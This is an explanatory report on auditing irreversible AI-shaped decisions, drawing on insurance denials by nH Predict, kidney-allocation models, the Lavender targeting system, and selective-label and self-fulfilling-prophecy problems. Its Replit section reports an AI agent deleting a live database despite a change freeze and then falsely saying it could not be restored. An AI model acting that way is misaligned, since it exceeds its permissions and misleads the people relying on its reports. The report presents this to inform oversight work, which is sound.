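# Auditing high-stakes, irreversible decisions made by AI systems

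## What counts as an irreversible AI decision, and what is an audit of one?

Auditing an AI decision means checking a choice that an AI system made, or in effect settled, against a stated standard. The auditor must be someone other than the decision-maker. Most of what we know about how well such audits work comes from people reviewing other people's decisions, mainly in medicine. Auditing is hardest when nobody can undo the decision, as when a patient goes without treatment, a donated organ goes to someone else, a weapon fires, or a private file reaches a stranger.

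In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm from the care-management company NaviHealth estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, which ran a private version of the public Medicare programme, stopped paying for her care on day 17. According to her medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated such cases for the health-news outlet STAT, report that she had spent her life savings by the time a federal judge ruled on her case, more than a year later. The judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

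Walter had stayed on at her own expense, so the ruling could at least give her a claim to the money. A patient who cannot pay goes without care, and a later ruling cannot restore the weeks they missed. An executive at a New York hospice told Ross and Herman that appeals can take up to two and a half years for people with three months to live, so the patient dies before the appeal ends.

### Who took the decision?

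A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the company's algorithm "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need. But two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day figure when asserting that Walter no longer met the coverage criteria.

An AI decision is one that an AI system takes itself, or one that a person signs after the system has in effect settled it. The definition includes the second kind because looking only at who signed would miss important cases. Some academic definitions are broader. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes any decision about a person that someone bases even partly on automated output, which would cover a doctor's decision that gives a risk score slight weight among twenty other factors.

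In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, held that a credit score can itself be the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only sold scores and that lenders made the decisions. On that view, she could not get an explanation from either, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender did not have the information. According to the law firm TLT, the deciding fact was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

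Auditors can measure how often people depart from the system's output, but a low rate doesn't show that the review is careless, since a careful reviewer of an excellent system would rarely depart from it either. Auditors also have to check whether the person could have refused. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK data-protection regulator, the ICO, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the person should have the authority and discretion to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and weigh the relevant data. The person should do this for every decision, not just a sample.

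Those criteria matter in the litigation over NaviHealth's tool. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which patients and their families filed against NaviHealth's owner, UnitedHealth, alleges that managers set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the projected days and disciplined staff who deviated. On a projection like Walter's, 1% is about four hours. No court has found this allegation to be true, but if it is, an auditor should not count the employee's signature as a separate judgment. Organisations can also be wrong about their own practice. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded, in a passage that the legal publisher Chambers reproduces, that many of those automating recruitment were probably taking decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

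### What "irreversible" means

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effect on the people or things concerned. Some irreversible effects are still compensable, meaning that someone can partly make up for them, for example by paying a person who has lost a limb.

Computer scientists have made these ideas precise for software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other programs. *Revisable by Design* (2026) borrows its definitions from database theory of the 1980s and early 1990s. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was:

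exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here "id" means no change. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some follow-up leaves the world in an acceptable state, and irreversible if no such follow-up exists or its cost is prohibitive. People can disagree about what is acceptable. For example, an insurer may consider a refunded bill an acceptable outcome, while the patient who spent a year fighting for the refund may not.

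Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A disclosure fails the third condition as soon as an outsider receives the information, however good the backups. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undoing in terms of consequences, since cancelling a command does not remove data that someone has already copied. Restoring can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored an earlier copy of a file that a second person had since edited, the restoration was exact but erased that person's work.

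A decision can also become irreversible over time. On day 17 the insurer could have reversed Walter's denial by resuming payment. Once a patient has gone home and lost strength, the same denial can no longer be reversed.

Whether a decision can be reversed is a separate question from how much harm it does. A clinic that emails a trivial test result to the wrong address does little harm, but nobody can make the recipient forget it. A bank that sends ten million dollars to the wrong account has a serious problem, but it may recover all of the money within a week. (*Task-State Governance* (2026), however, classifies completed financial settlements as irreversible, along with deleted archives. That is fair for a program that can only send the payment, but less so for an institution with a legal right to reclaim the money.) An action that someone later compensates for can still do serious harm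 in the meantime, as in Walter's case, which is why Waghmare and Sufi warn against using reversibility as a stand-in for severity.

### Auditing a system and auditing a decision

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed beforehand. Auditors can be more or less independent. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes audits that a company conducts on its own products from audits by a contractual partner and audits by an outside party. A company's own audit team can meet the definition if it did not make the decision, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

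"Audit" also covers two different jobs. One is auditing a system, which means running or collecting many cases and measuring rates. Raji and colleagues give the example of the regular face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. For years, the tests did not show that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, a disparity that no single mistaken match could have revealed.

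An audit of a decision examines one case and its record. The bias-checking tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) can audit either individual decisions or a whole period's decisions together. In one mode, it processes all the hiring decisions from a period and reports whether some groups fared worse. In the other, it examines each decision as it happens and sends suspect ones to a person before the rejection is final. The rejected candidate can then learn that she would have advanced if stand-ins for traits such as her sex or race had not lowered her score by a stated number of points, and she can contest this.

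Measuring a system's error rate and reviewing its individual decisions can't replace each other. If a system is right in 98 cases out of 100, the family of a patient whose care it refused still doesn't know whether that refusal was one of the two errors. A reviewer who finds one wrong refusal can't tell whether such errors occur in one case in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Process or outcome?

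An auditor can call a decision wrong because it turned out badly, or because it was unreasonable given what the decision-maker knew or could readily have found out. English courts mostly apply the second standard when they review public bodies. According to Cobbe and colleagues, judges ask whether the process was correct and generally don't ask whether the result was right. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that US courts also review an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it gives later.

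A right decision can turn out badly, so an auditor can't judge a decision by its outcome alone. Suppose a treatment saves one patient in every hundred and kills five. A doctor is right to withhold it, even though it would have saved about one in a hundred of her patients. An auditor who judged her by that one case would condemn a right decision. When a decision is irreversible, there is also usually no way to see what the other choice would have led to.

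The process standard also has a serious weakness for AI. Staff can follow a procedure exactly while the model behind it is wrong about a whole class of patients, and only outcomes counted over many cases will reveal the error. Outcomes are therefore most useful for auditing a system, and process for auditing a single decision. A single decision is wrong if the other choice was better on the information available at the time, by a standard fixed in advance. An auditor of Walter's case would not need to know how her shoulder healed, because the notes about her pain and her walker already existed when the payments stopped.

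### Three designs for review

In a case review, a reviewer reads the record of an individual case after the decision has taken effect and judges whether the decision was right. If the decision was irreversible, the review may lead to compensation or a corrected file for the person concerned, but it can't undo the decision. It can still improve later decisions by prompting changes to the rule, the software or the training of the people who sign the decisions. Walter's hearing before the federal judge worked much like this.

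A second opinion is a separate judgment of the same case, by a human or a machine, that must be made before the decision takes effect. It can therefore change the decision, which is why, under the ICO's guidance, a person's involvement counts only if it comes before the decision is applied and while the result is still open. Waiting for it delays the decision, and in an emergency that delay can do irreparable harm.

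Public reporting means publishing decisions, error rates or incidents outside the organisation. It generally covers many cases and comes after them, so it seldom helps the people whose cases are in the figures. It can change what regulators and future patients do, and perhaps how an organisation behaves when it knows the figures will be published. When Ross and Herman wrote, NaviHealth had published no scientific study of its algorithm's performance in practice, so outsiders had no error rate to look up. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes reporting that starts earlier, for decisions that people make at AI companies, such as whether to release a model. Staff would write the record before acting, a supervisor would read all of it, and the public would see a summary of who owned the decision and whether anyone had challenged it.

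### What the record must hold

Each design depends on what somebody kept. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks for the data used, the model version, the output and the human operator's decision, and Cobbe and colleagues add time stamps and any exceptional events. For one irreversible decision the minimum comes to this:

- The inputs as the system received them, because someone may since have corrected the file.
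- The version of the system and its settings, because the supplier may since have replaced it.
- The output, in the form in which the person saw it.
- The human step: who looked, what else they consulted, whether they had the power to refuse, and what they did.
- The time of each step, and how long the person took. A signature four seconds after the output appeared is informative.

Cobbe and colleagues stress that the record must show what actually happened, since daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. They also warn against logging everything, because the volume can overwhelm a reviewer.

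A reviewer who has the inputs, version and settings may be able to run the case again, but that won't produce the kind of reasons a doctor or judge gives. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an advanced AI system's reasons exist, if anywhere, in internal activity that people cannot currently interpret, and that accountability therefore needs a new form of record. Brandes sets a test that doesn't depend on reading the model's internals. A record is sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see what it may and may not be relied on for, work it out again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must therefore include the rule that led from output to action, which technical logs easily omit. For example, somebody chose the rule "stop paying on day 17" to act on the output "16.6 days".

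Real records can be far from complete. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post or an account, and Brandes examined 25 of the published statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. This is only a hint about other fields, because the sample is small, a language model coded the statements with Brandes checking its work, and content moderation is very different from nursing care. A complete record may also be false, and in Brandes's tests on invented records, a false one passed every automatic check.

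The company that holds the information an auditor needs may also refuse to share it. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy when it refused to disclose how it weighted its data. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients and doctors who asked for the algorithm's reports were told they were proprietary, although NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself.

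### Two ways for an audit to fail

An auditor can pass a wrong decision or condemn a right one even when the record is complete and truthful. Reviewer sensitivity, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer recognises as wrong, measures only the first kind of error, so a reviewer who condemned every decision would have perfect sensitivity.

The number of decisions a reviewer overturns is a poor guide to how often a system errs, because reviewers can miss wrong decisions and overturn right ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals of care are wrong. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% catches 40 of them and misses 10. If the reviewer also overturns 10% of the 950 right refusals, that adds 95, for a total of 135 overturned refusals, of which about 70% were right.

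An audit can miss an error or wrongly condemn a sound decision, and which failure does more harm depends on when the review takes place. After the fact, a missed error lets a bad practice continue, while an unjust condemnation makes the next decision-maker more cautious, which may hurt somebody else. Before the act, a reviewer who wrongly blocks a transplant can do harm as permanent as the harm the review was meant to prevent.

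## Where do AI systems already make or shape irreversible decisions?

AI systems already influence who keeps getting nursing care, whom an army bombs and what happens to a company's data. Researchers are also testing a system that would help place donated kidneys. Of these uses, the one in health insurance is the most thoroughly documented because patients sued.

### Health insurance: nH Predict

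Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that patients and families filed in November 2023 over NaviHealth's nH Predict tool. The same tool produced the 16.6-day estimate for Frances Walter.

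UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken's medical records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial. It denies most of the other allegations about his care or says it lacks the knowledge to confirm them.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the company uses nH Predict. The software estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help they will need, and where similar patients went afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes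 to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. They apply Medicare's criteria and, the company says, decide "without relying on nH Predict". A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, also told the trade outlet Becker's that physicians make these determinations, "not AI" (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

If that is right, the physicians' denials are not AI decisions in the sense used here. But according to the same court filing, coordinators also consult nH Predict when they schedule the next review of whether a patient still needs care. A short estimate can therefore bring forward the first review of whether payment should stop. The company stresses that coordinators set the schedule using clinical judgment, and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. Still, an auditor who read only the physicians' denials would miss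 any effect the software had on which cases reached a physician, and when. In Walter's case, a NaviHealth medical director did cite the tool's figure, though that was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth.

The lawsuit is unlikely to establish whether the denials were medically right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. According to UnitedHealth's description of the ruling, those claims would have required the court to decide whether patients were entitled to more care and whether the clinical judgments were reasonable. The two surviving contract claims concern whether the company kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court could rule on that promise without deciding whether any denial was medically correct.

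However, the suit has forced UnitedHealth to hand over some of its records. By February 2026 the company had produced nearly 55,000 pages, and on 9 March a magistrate judge ordered it to produce much more, including material on its claims practices going back to January 2017. According to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026), the plaintiffs may now ask about the goals behind the tool and whether the company meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed this because the plaintiffs' allegations concerned the company's contractual promises. UnitedHealth then needed an extra month, and its lawyers cited the difficulty of collecting records "going back nearly nine years" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*).

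The case was still far from a verdict in the autumn of 2026. At a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The new defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars damages over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It matters because the plaintiffs are seeking money. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes their losses as the extra premium that customers paid for a review process they did not get or, alternatively, as compensation for the broken contract. When UnitedHealth filed its answer on 4 September, the court had not yet certified a class, which would let the named patients sue on behalf of its other members.

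The 90% error rate that news stories and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did so. If those figures are right, then for every 10,000 patients who received denials, about 20 appealed and 18 won. These appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate among the rest lower, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. The newsletter also reports that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials in requests that NaviHealth had processed, but that figure, too, leaves out denials that nobody appealed. High reversal rates are a good reason to examine a random sample of uncontested denials, but they can't replace that sample.

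### Donated organs: auditing rules before anyone uses them

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from dead donors in the US were never transplanted. A national system ranks the compatible candidates for each kidney, and a local organ procurement organisation offers it to them in order. The kidney deteriorates while the offers go out. If staff believe it will spoil before anyone accepts, they may skip people higher on the list.

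Both errors are irreversible. If staff keep to the list for too long, the kidney goes to waste. If they abandon it too early, a patient with higher priority loses the kidney to one with lower priority. The skipped patient may get another offer, but only if they live long enough and stay well enough for surgery.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, built a model to advise on this choice and tested it on past cases. Nobody has acted on its recommendations. Staff at the procurement organisations still decide whether to leave the sequence, and transplant programmes accept or refuse the offers. (Some automation is already in place: programmes can set filters that decline offers without a clinician looking at each one.)

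The model estimates the probability *p* that someone in the first 100 places on the list will accept the kidney. The authors assign a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, and a cost of β to moving an easy-to-place one out of it. The expected cost of staying in sequence is then 1 − *p*, and the expected cost of leaving it is β*p*. Staying is at least as good when

*p* ≥ 1/(1 + β)

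The main value of β is 0.5, which treats risking the loss of a kidney as twice as bad as bypassing a patient unnecessarily. At this value, a kidney leaves the sequence if its chance of early acceptance is below two thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance would leave, since the expected penalty is 0.4 for staying and 0.3 for leaving, even though it would probably have been accepted in sequence. Someone who thought the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at one half and keep the same kidney in sequence.

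The system relies mainly on two sets of readable rules, one from a single decision tree and the other from a larger collection of trees. A typical rule selects kidneys within a certain range of quality and with a certain level of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when kidneys work badly. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for the share of such kidneys that were accepted early. A rule set supports an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If both sets support the same action, or one supports it and the other is inconclusive, the system recommends that action. If both are inconclusive or they contradict each other, the system defers to a person.

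On 21,574 test kidneys, the system made a recommendation for 93.5% and deferred the other 6.5%. A more complex model stood in for the human reviewer, so how well people would handle the deferred cases is unknown.

When both rule sets agreed, the recommendation matched what later happened about 85% of the time. When only the decision tree was confident, this fell to about 57%. Part of that drop is deliberate, because the chosen penalties favour moving a kidney even if it is only slightly more likely than not to be accepted early.

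The bigger problem is that the rules describe what transplant programmes did, which may not be what they should have done. If surgeons refused a type of kidney out of caution that later research showed was unnecessary, the model will learn that such kidneys are hard to place and recommend moving them out of sequence.

The researchers therefore had a language-model agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6, audit 113 of the rules by finding 10 to 20 papers and comparing each rule with them. The agent could keep the rule's recommendation ("decide"), send the rule to a physician ("defer") or propose the opposite action ("deviate"). It kept 62, deferred 43 and proposed reversing eight. All eight would have moved kidneys out of sequence, and the agent suggested keeping those kidneys in sequence.

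One of the eight covers kidneys with good quality scores but very high creatinine, from donors whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. The confidence interval for the share of such kidneys accepted early is 16% to 53%. The agent cited recent studies suggesting that a sudden injury to the donor's kidneys, which raises creatinine, does not necessarily make the transplant fail sooner. So the surgeons who refused these kidneys may have been too cautious.

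This is a promising way to audit, since a clinician can read 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 cases, and before anyone loses a kidney. But the analysis, which Pollack and colleagues call exploratory, is weak evidence that the agent audits well. The agent chose its own literature and developed its own criteria. The researchers encouraged it to be permissive in deciding and deviating, and told it to prioritise rules driven by creatinine, so it is unsurprising that six of the eight reversals concern creatinine. The other two concern scarring in the kidney, and the studies behind them covered only kidneys of lower quality than those the rules apply to. The agent gave individual reasons for the eight reversals and several deferrals, but sorted the remaining rules by group. Clinicians have yet to validate the results. The researchers also report no test in which they gave the agent rules already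 known to be wrong, so it is unknown how reliably it would catch them.

The study's estimate of the benefit needs similar care. The system flagged 70% of the good-quality discarded kidneys in the test data, and the study projects that it could have flagged about 3,700 discarded kidneys of all kinds in 2023. But a flagged kidney may still go unused. The model predicts whether someone will accept a kidney, not whether the transplant will work, and it doesn't choose a recipient. The study also excluded donors with a recorded out-of-sequence placement, so it can't show what would have happened to the flagged kidneys if they had been offered out of sequence.

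### Military targeting: Lavender

Much of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli military system used in Gaza, comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

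An officer still had to approve each target. One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to check that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The sources also said an early check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

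The Israeli military rejects this description. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. Analysts who do that are making a judgment separate from the system's output, but if 20-second reviews were typical, Lavender's output had in effect settled the decision before anyone signed. Records of what each officer consulted, and for how long, could resolve the disagreement, but the public has not seen them.

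Review after the strikes also appears to have been limited. Abraham's sources said that for low-ranking targets the army dropped its usual check on whether the strike had killed the intended person. In August 2025 the British charity Action on Armed Violence counted 52 cases since October 2023 in which the military had said it would investigate alleged wrongdoing by its forces, and found that 88% had ended without a finding of fault or remained unresolved. These cases cover all kinds of alleged misconduct, so they are weak evidence about Lavender itself, but they suggest that a family whose relative was killed because of a mistaken entry could not count on an answer.

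### Software agents: the Replit deletion

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. No one approved the deletion, because the agent had permission to run the command itself.

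When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that the database could not be restored. He tried anyway and it worked, so the deletion was reversible. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that he could still recover.

Lemkin published screenshots of the exchange as it happened, so outsiders could see both the command and the agent's later account of it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised an internal review, and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. That separation addresses the cause more directly than telling an agent to respect a freeze. The incident shows why auditors need to check an agent's explanation, including any claim about what can be undone, against system logs and backups.

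### Volume, speed and record

Insurance involves by far the most decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on advance approval in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, though software did not shape all of these. Lavender reportedly listed tens of thousands of names, and the US system handles tens of thousands of donated kidneys a year. The Replit case involved one database, but a company can run many copies of an agent at once.

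The time a person spends on each decision is harder to establish. Plaintiffs in a separate suit against the insurer Cigna allege that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. No comparable figure is public for UnitedHealth's medical directors. The company has agreed to tell the plaintiffs suing it how many notices ending coverage it issued, and dividing the physicians' working hours by that number would give a rough upper limit on the time available for each. There was no human review at Replit. With kidneys, a longer review can do harm because the organ deteriorates in the meantime.

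The kidney record is by far the best of the four. It preserves the order of the offers, each response and the recorded reasons for refusal, because US policy is meant to make the sequence auditable. But it doesn't show whether an acceptance was for the left or the right kidney, and Pollack and colleagues had to infer this for about 23% of donors. UnitedHealth holds extensive records, but the plaintiffs litigated for more than two years to get the order for broad access to them. The military that used Lavender still holds the system's records.

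## Why can the record of an irreversible decision hide its errors?

Even a complete and truthful record may not show what the other decision would have led to (the counterfactual outcome), which is the fact an auditor most needs. An auditor can sometimes estimate it from similar cases in which someone decided the other way. If nobody ever did, the record may contain no trace of errors, however many there were.

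### Selective labels

A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases her. Similarly, a lender finds out which of its borrowers repay, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the outcome (the "label") is visible only for cases that were decided one way.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and sees 540 of those borrowers repay. It knows that 90% of its approvals turned out well, but not how many of the 400 applicants it refused would have repaid. That number could be anything from none to all of them, so the share of all 1,000 applicants who would have repaid lies between 54% and 94%.

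A model trained on these records has the same gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such a model estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of outcome *Y* for a person with characteristics *X* whom a human had already chosen to release or lend to, not P(*Y* | *X*), the chance for anyone with those characteristics. The two can differ widely because the human may have noticed something that never entered the data.

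The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on visible outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. For example, if judges refused bail to people who would not have reoffended, those errors would be missing from the figures.

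Statisticians often deal with missing outcomes by letting visible cases stand in for similar invisible ones. If a lender approves one in four applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant counts four times. This requires two assumptions:

- Among applicants who look alike in the data, the lender's choice must not depend on anything else that predicts repayment. Statisticians call this "missing at random".
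- Every kind of applicant must have had a real chance of approval. This is called overlap, or positivity.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the second assumption rarely holds when experts make the decisions, because experts agree about the cases they find easy. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges have never released a certain kind of defendant, the record contains no observed outcomes for that group to weight more heavily.

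De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts where they agree. If experts almost never decide a certain kind of case in the way that would reveal the outcome, the method records their prediction as the outcome. The researchers tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports to investigate. It made little difference because staff confidently dismissed only a small number of calls. The method may be sensible for training a model if the experts agree because they are right. But it is circular for an audit, since it counts every unanimous decision as correct, including shared mistakes that an auditor should be looking for. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions to future work.

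### When the decision brings about the outcome

When a court detains a defendant, the record can't show what the defendant would have done if released. If doctors withdraw life support, the record does show an outcome, but the patient's death looks like confirmation that the patient was going to die. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it leads to an action that makes it come true.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after his heart stopped. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies. The decision may have been highly reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

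Suppose a model classifies 200 intensive-care patients as hopeless. Doctors withdraw treatment from all of them and all 200 die, so the record shows 200 correct predictions. If 10% would have survived with continued treatment, 20 of the deaths were avoidable, but the patients' charts don't show which ones.

A reviewer might find that someone misread a scan. But if the 20 patients had the same test results as everyone else and would have recovered for reasons medicine cannot yet detect, even careful reading will not identify them. More cases don't help either, because after 2,000 withdrawals the record would show 2,000 correct predictions.

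*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. In the invented example, 20 of the predictions were transformative and 180 were operative, because those patients would have died anyway. A self-fulfilling prediction therefore isn't necessarily wrong, but the two kinds leave identical records.

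Retraining the model on its own results can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant, so she doesn't get ECMO and dies. The hospital treats similar patients the same way, and a few years later it retrains the model on their deaths. The new model puts such patients' chance of survival at 0%. Even if ECMO has improved, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some of them.

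### A model can do harm and still look accurate

After introducing a model, hospitals often check it by measuring its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

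van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that this check can miss serious harm. Their hypothetical example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Experts advise it to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating the patients with the worst prognosis, whose tumours grow fast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre has therefore taken the treatment away from those who benefited and kept it for those who did not.

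A hypothetical example shows why the AUC doesn't reveal this. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. When the centre stops treating the second group, only 20 of them survive that long, while the first group still has 60 survivors. The survival gap between the groups has widened, so the AUC rises to 0.71, even though 20 more people have died.

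The proof applies under these conditions:

- Before the model arrived, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, treatment depends on the model's score, and the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the hospital then treats only patients with a good prognosis, and treatment doesn't lower either group's chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall. The change is harmful if the hospital withdraws treatment from a group that would have benefited. This result holds however accurate the model was on past data, so a good score in testing doesn't guarantee that using the model will help anyone.

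Real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and real models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues deliberately studied a simpler setting. Their proof doesn't show how often such harm occurs, but their simulations suggest that it can occur without extreme treatment effects.

An auditor who knows the old policy can still learn something from the AUC. If the cancer centre used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUC is a sign of harm. If it used to treat no one, the same rise is a sign of benefit, because the treatment is now helping the patients who get it. A lower AUC can also be a sign of benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, the warning looks like a false alarm. An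 auditor who judged the model only by its accuracy might therefore remove it even though it was saving lives.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted rates with actual ones. It would reveal the problem in the cancer example, at least at first, because the model predicts that 40% of the second group will survive and only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if the change in treatment made no difference to outcomes. But if the centre retrains the model to correct the mismatch, the new version will predict 20% and appear well calibrated.

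### What cardiac-arrest care shows

The best evidence on hidden errors of this kind concerns human decisions about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. In the US, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest and occurs in 40–80% of comatose survivors, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (2023).

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to estimate what would have happened to such patients with continued treatment. The study covered 1,431 deaths at one centre between 2010 and 2022. About 60% of the patients died after life support was withdrawn because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts saw the details of each case, including brain scans,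 and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive.

All the experts put the chance below 1% in 36.2% of cases. At least one expert put it at 1% or more in the other 63.8%, but all of them did so in only 15.9% of cases. At least one expert put it at 5% or more in 31% of cases, and at 10% or more in 14.2%.

These figures don't mean that 63.8% of the patients would have recovered. If each of those 913 people had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. The estimates are opinions about something nobody can observe, and the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others. Still, it is troubling that in almost half the cases, experts who saw the same evidence disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%.

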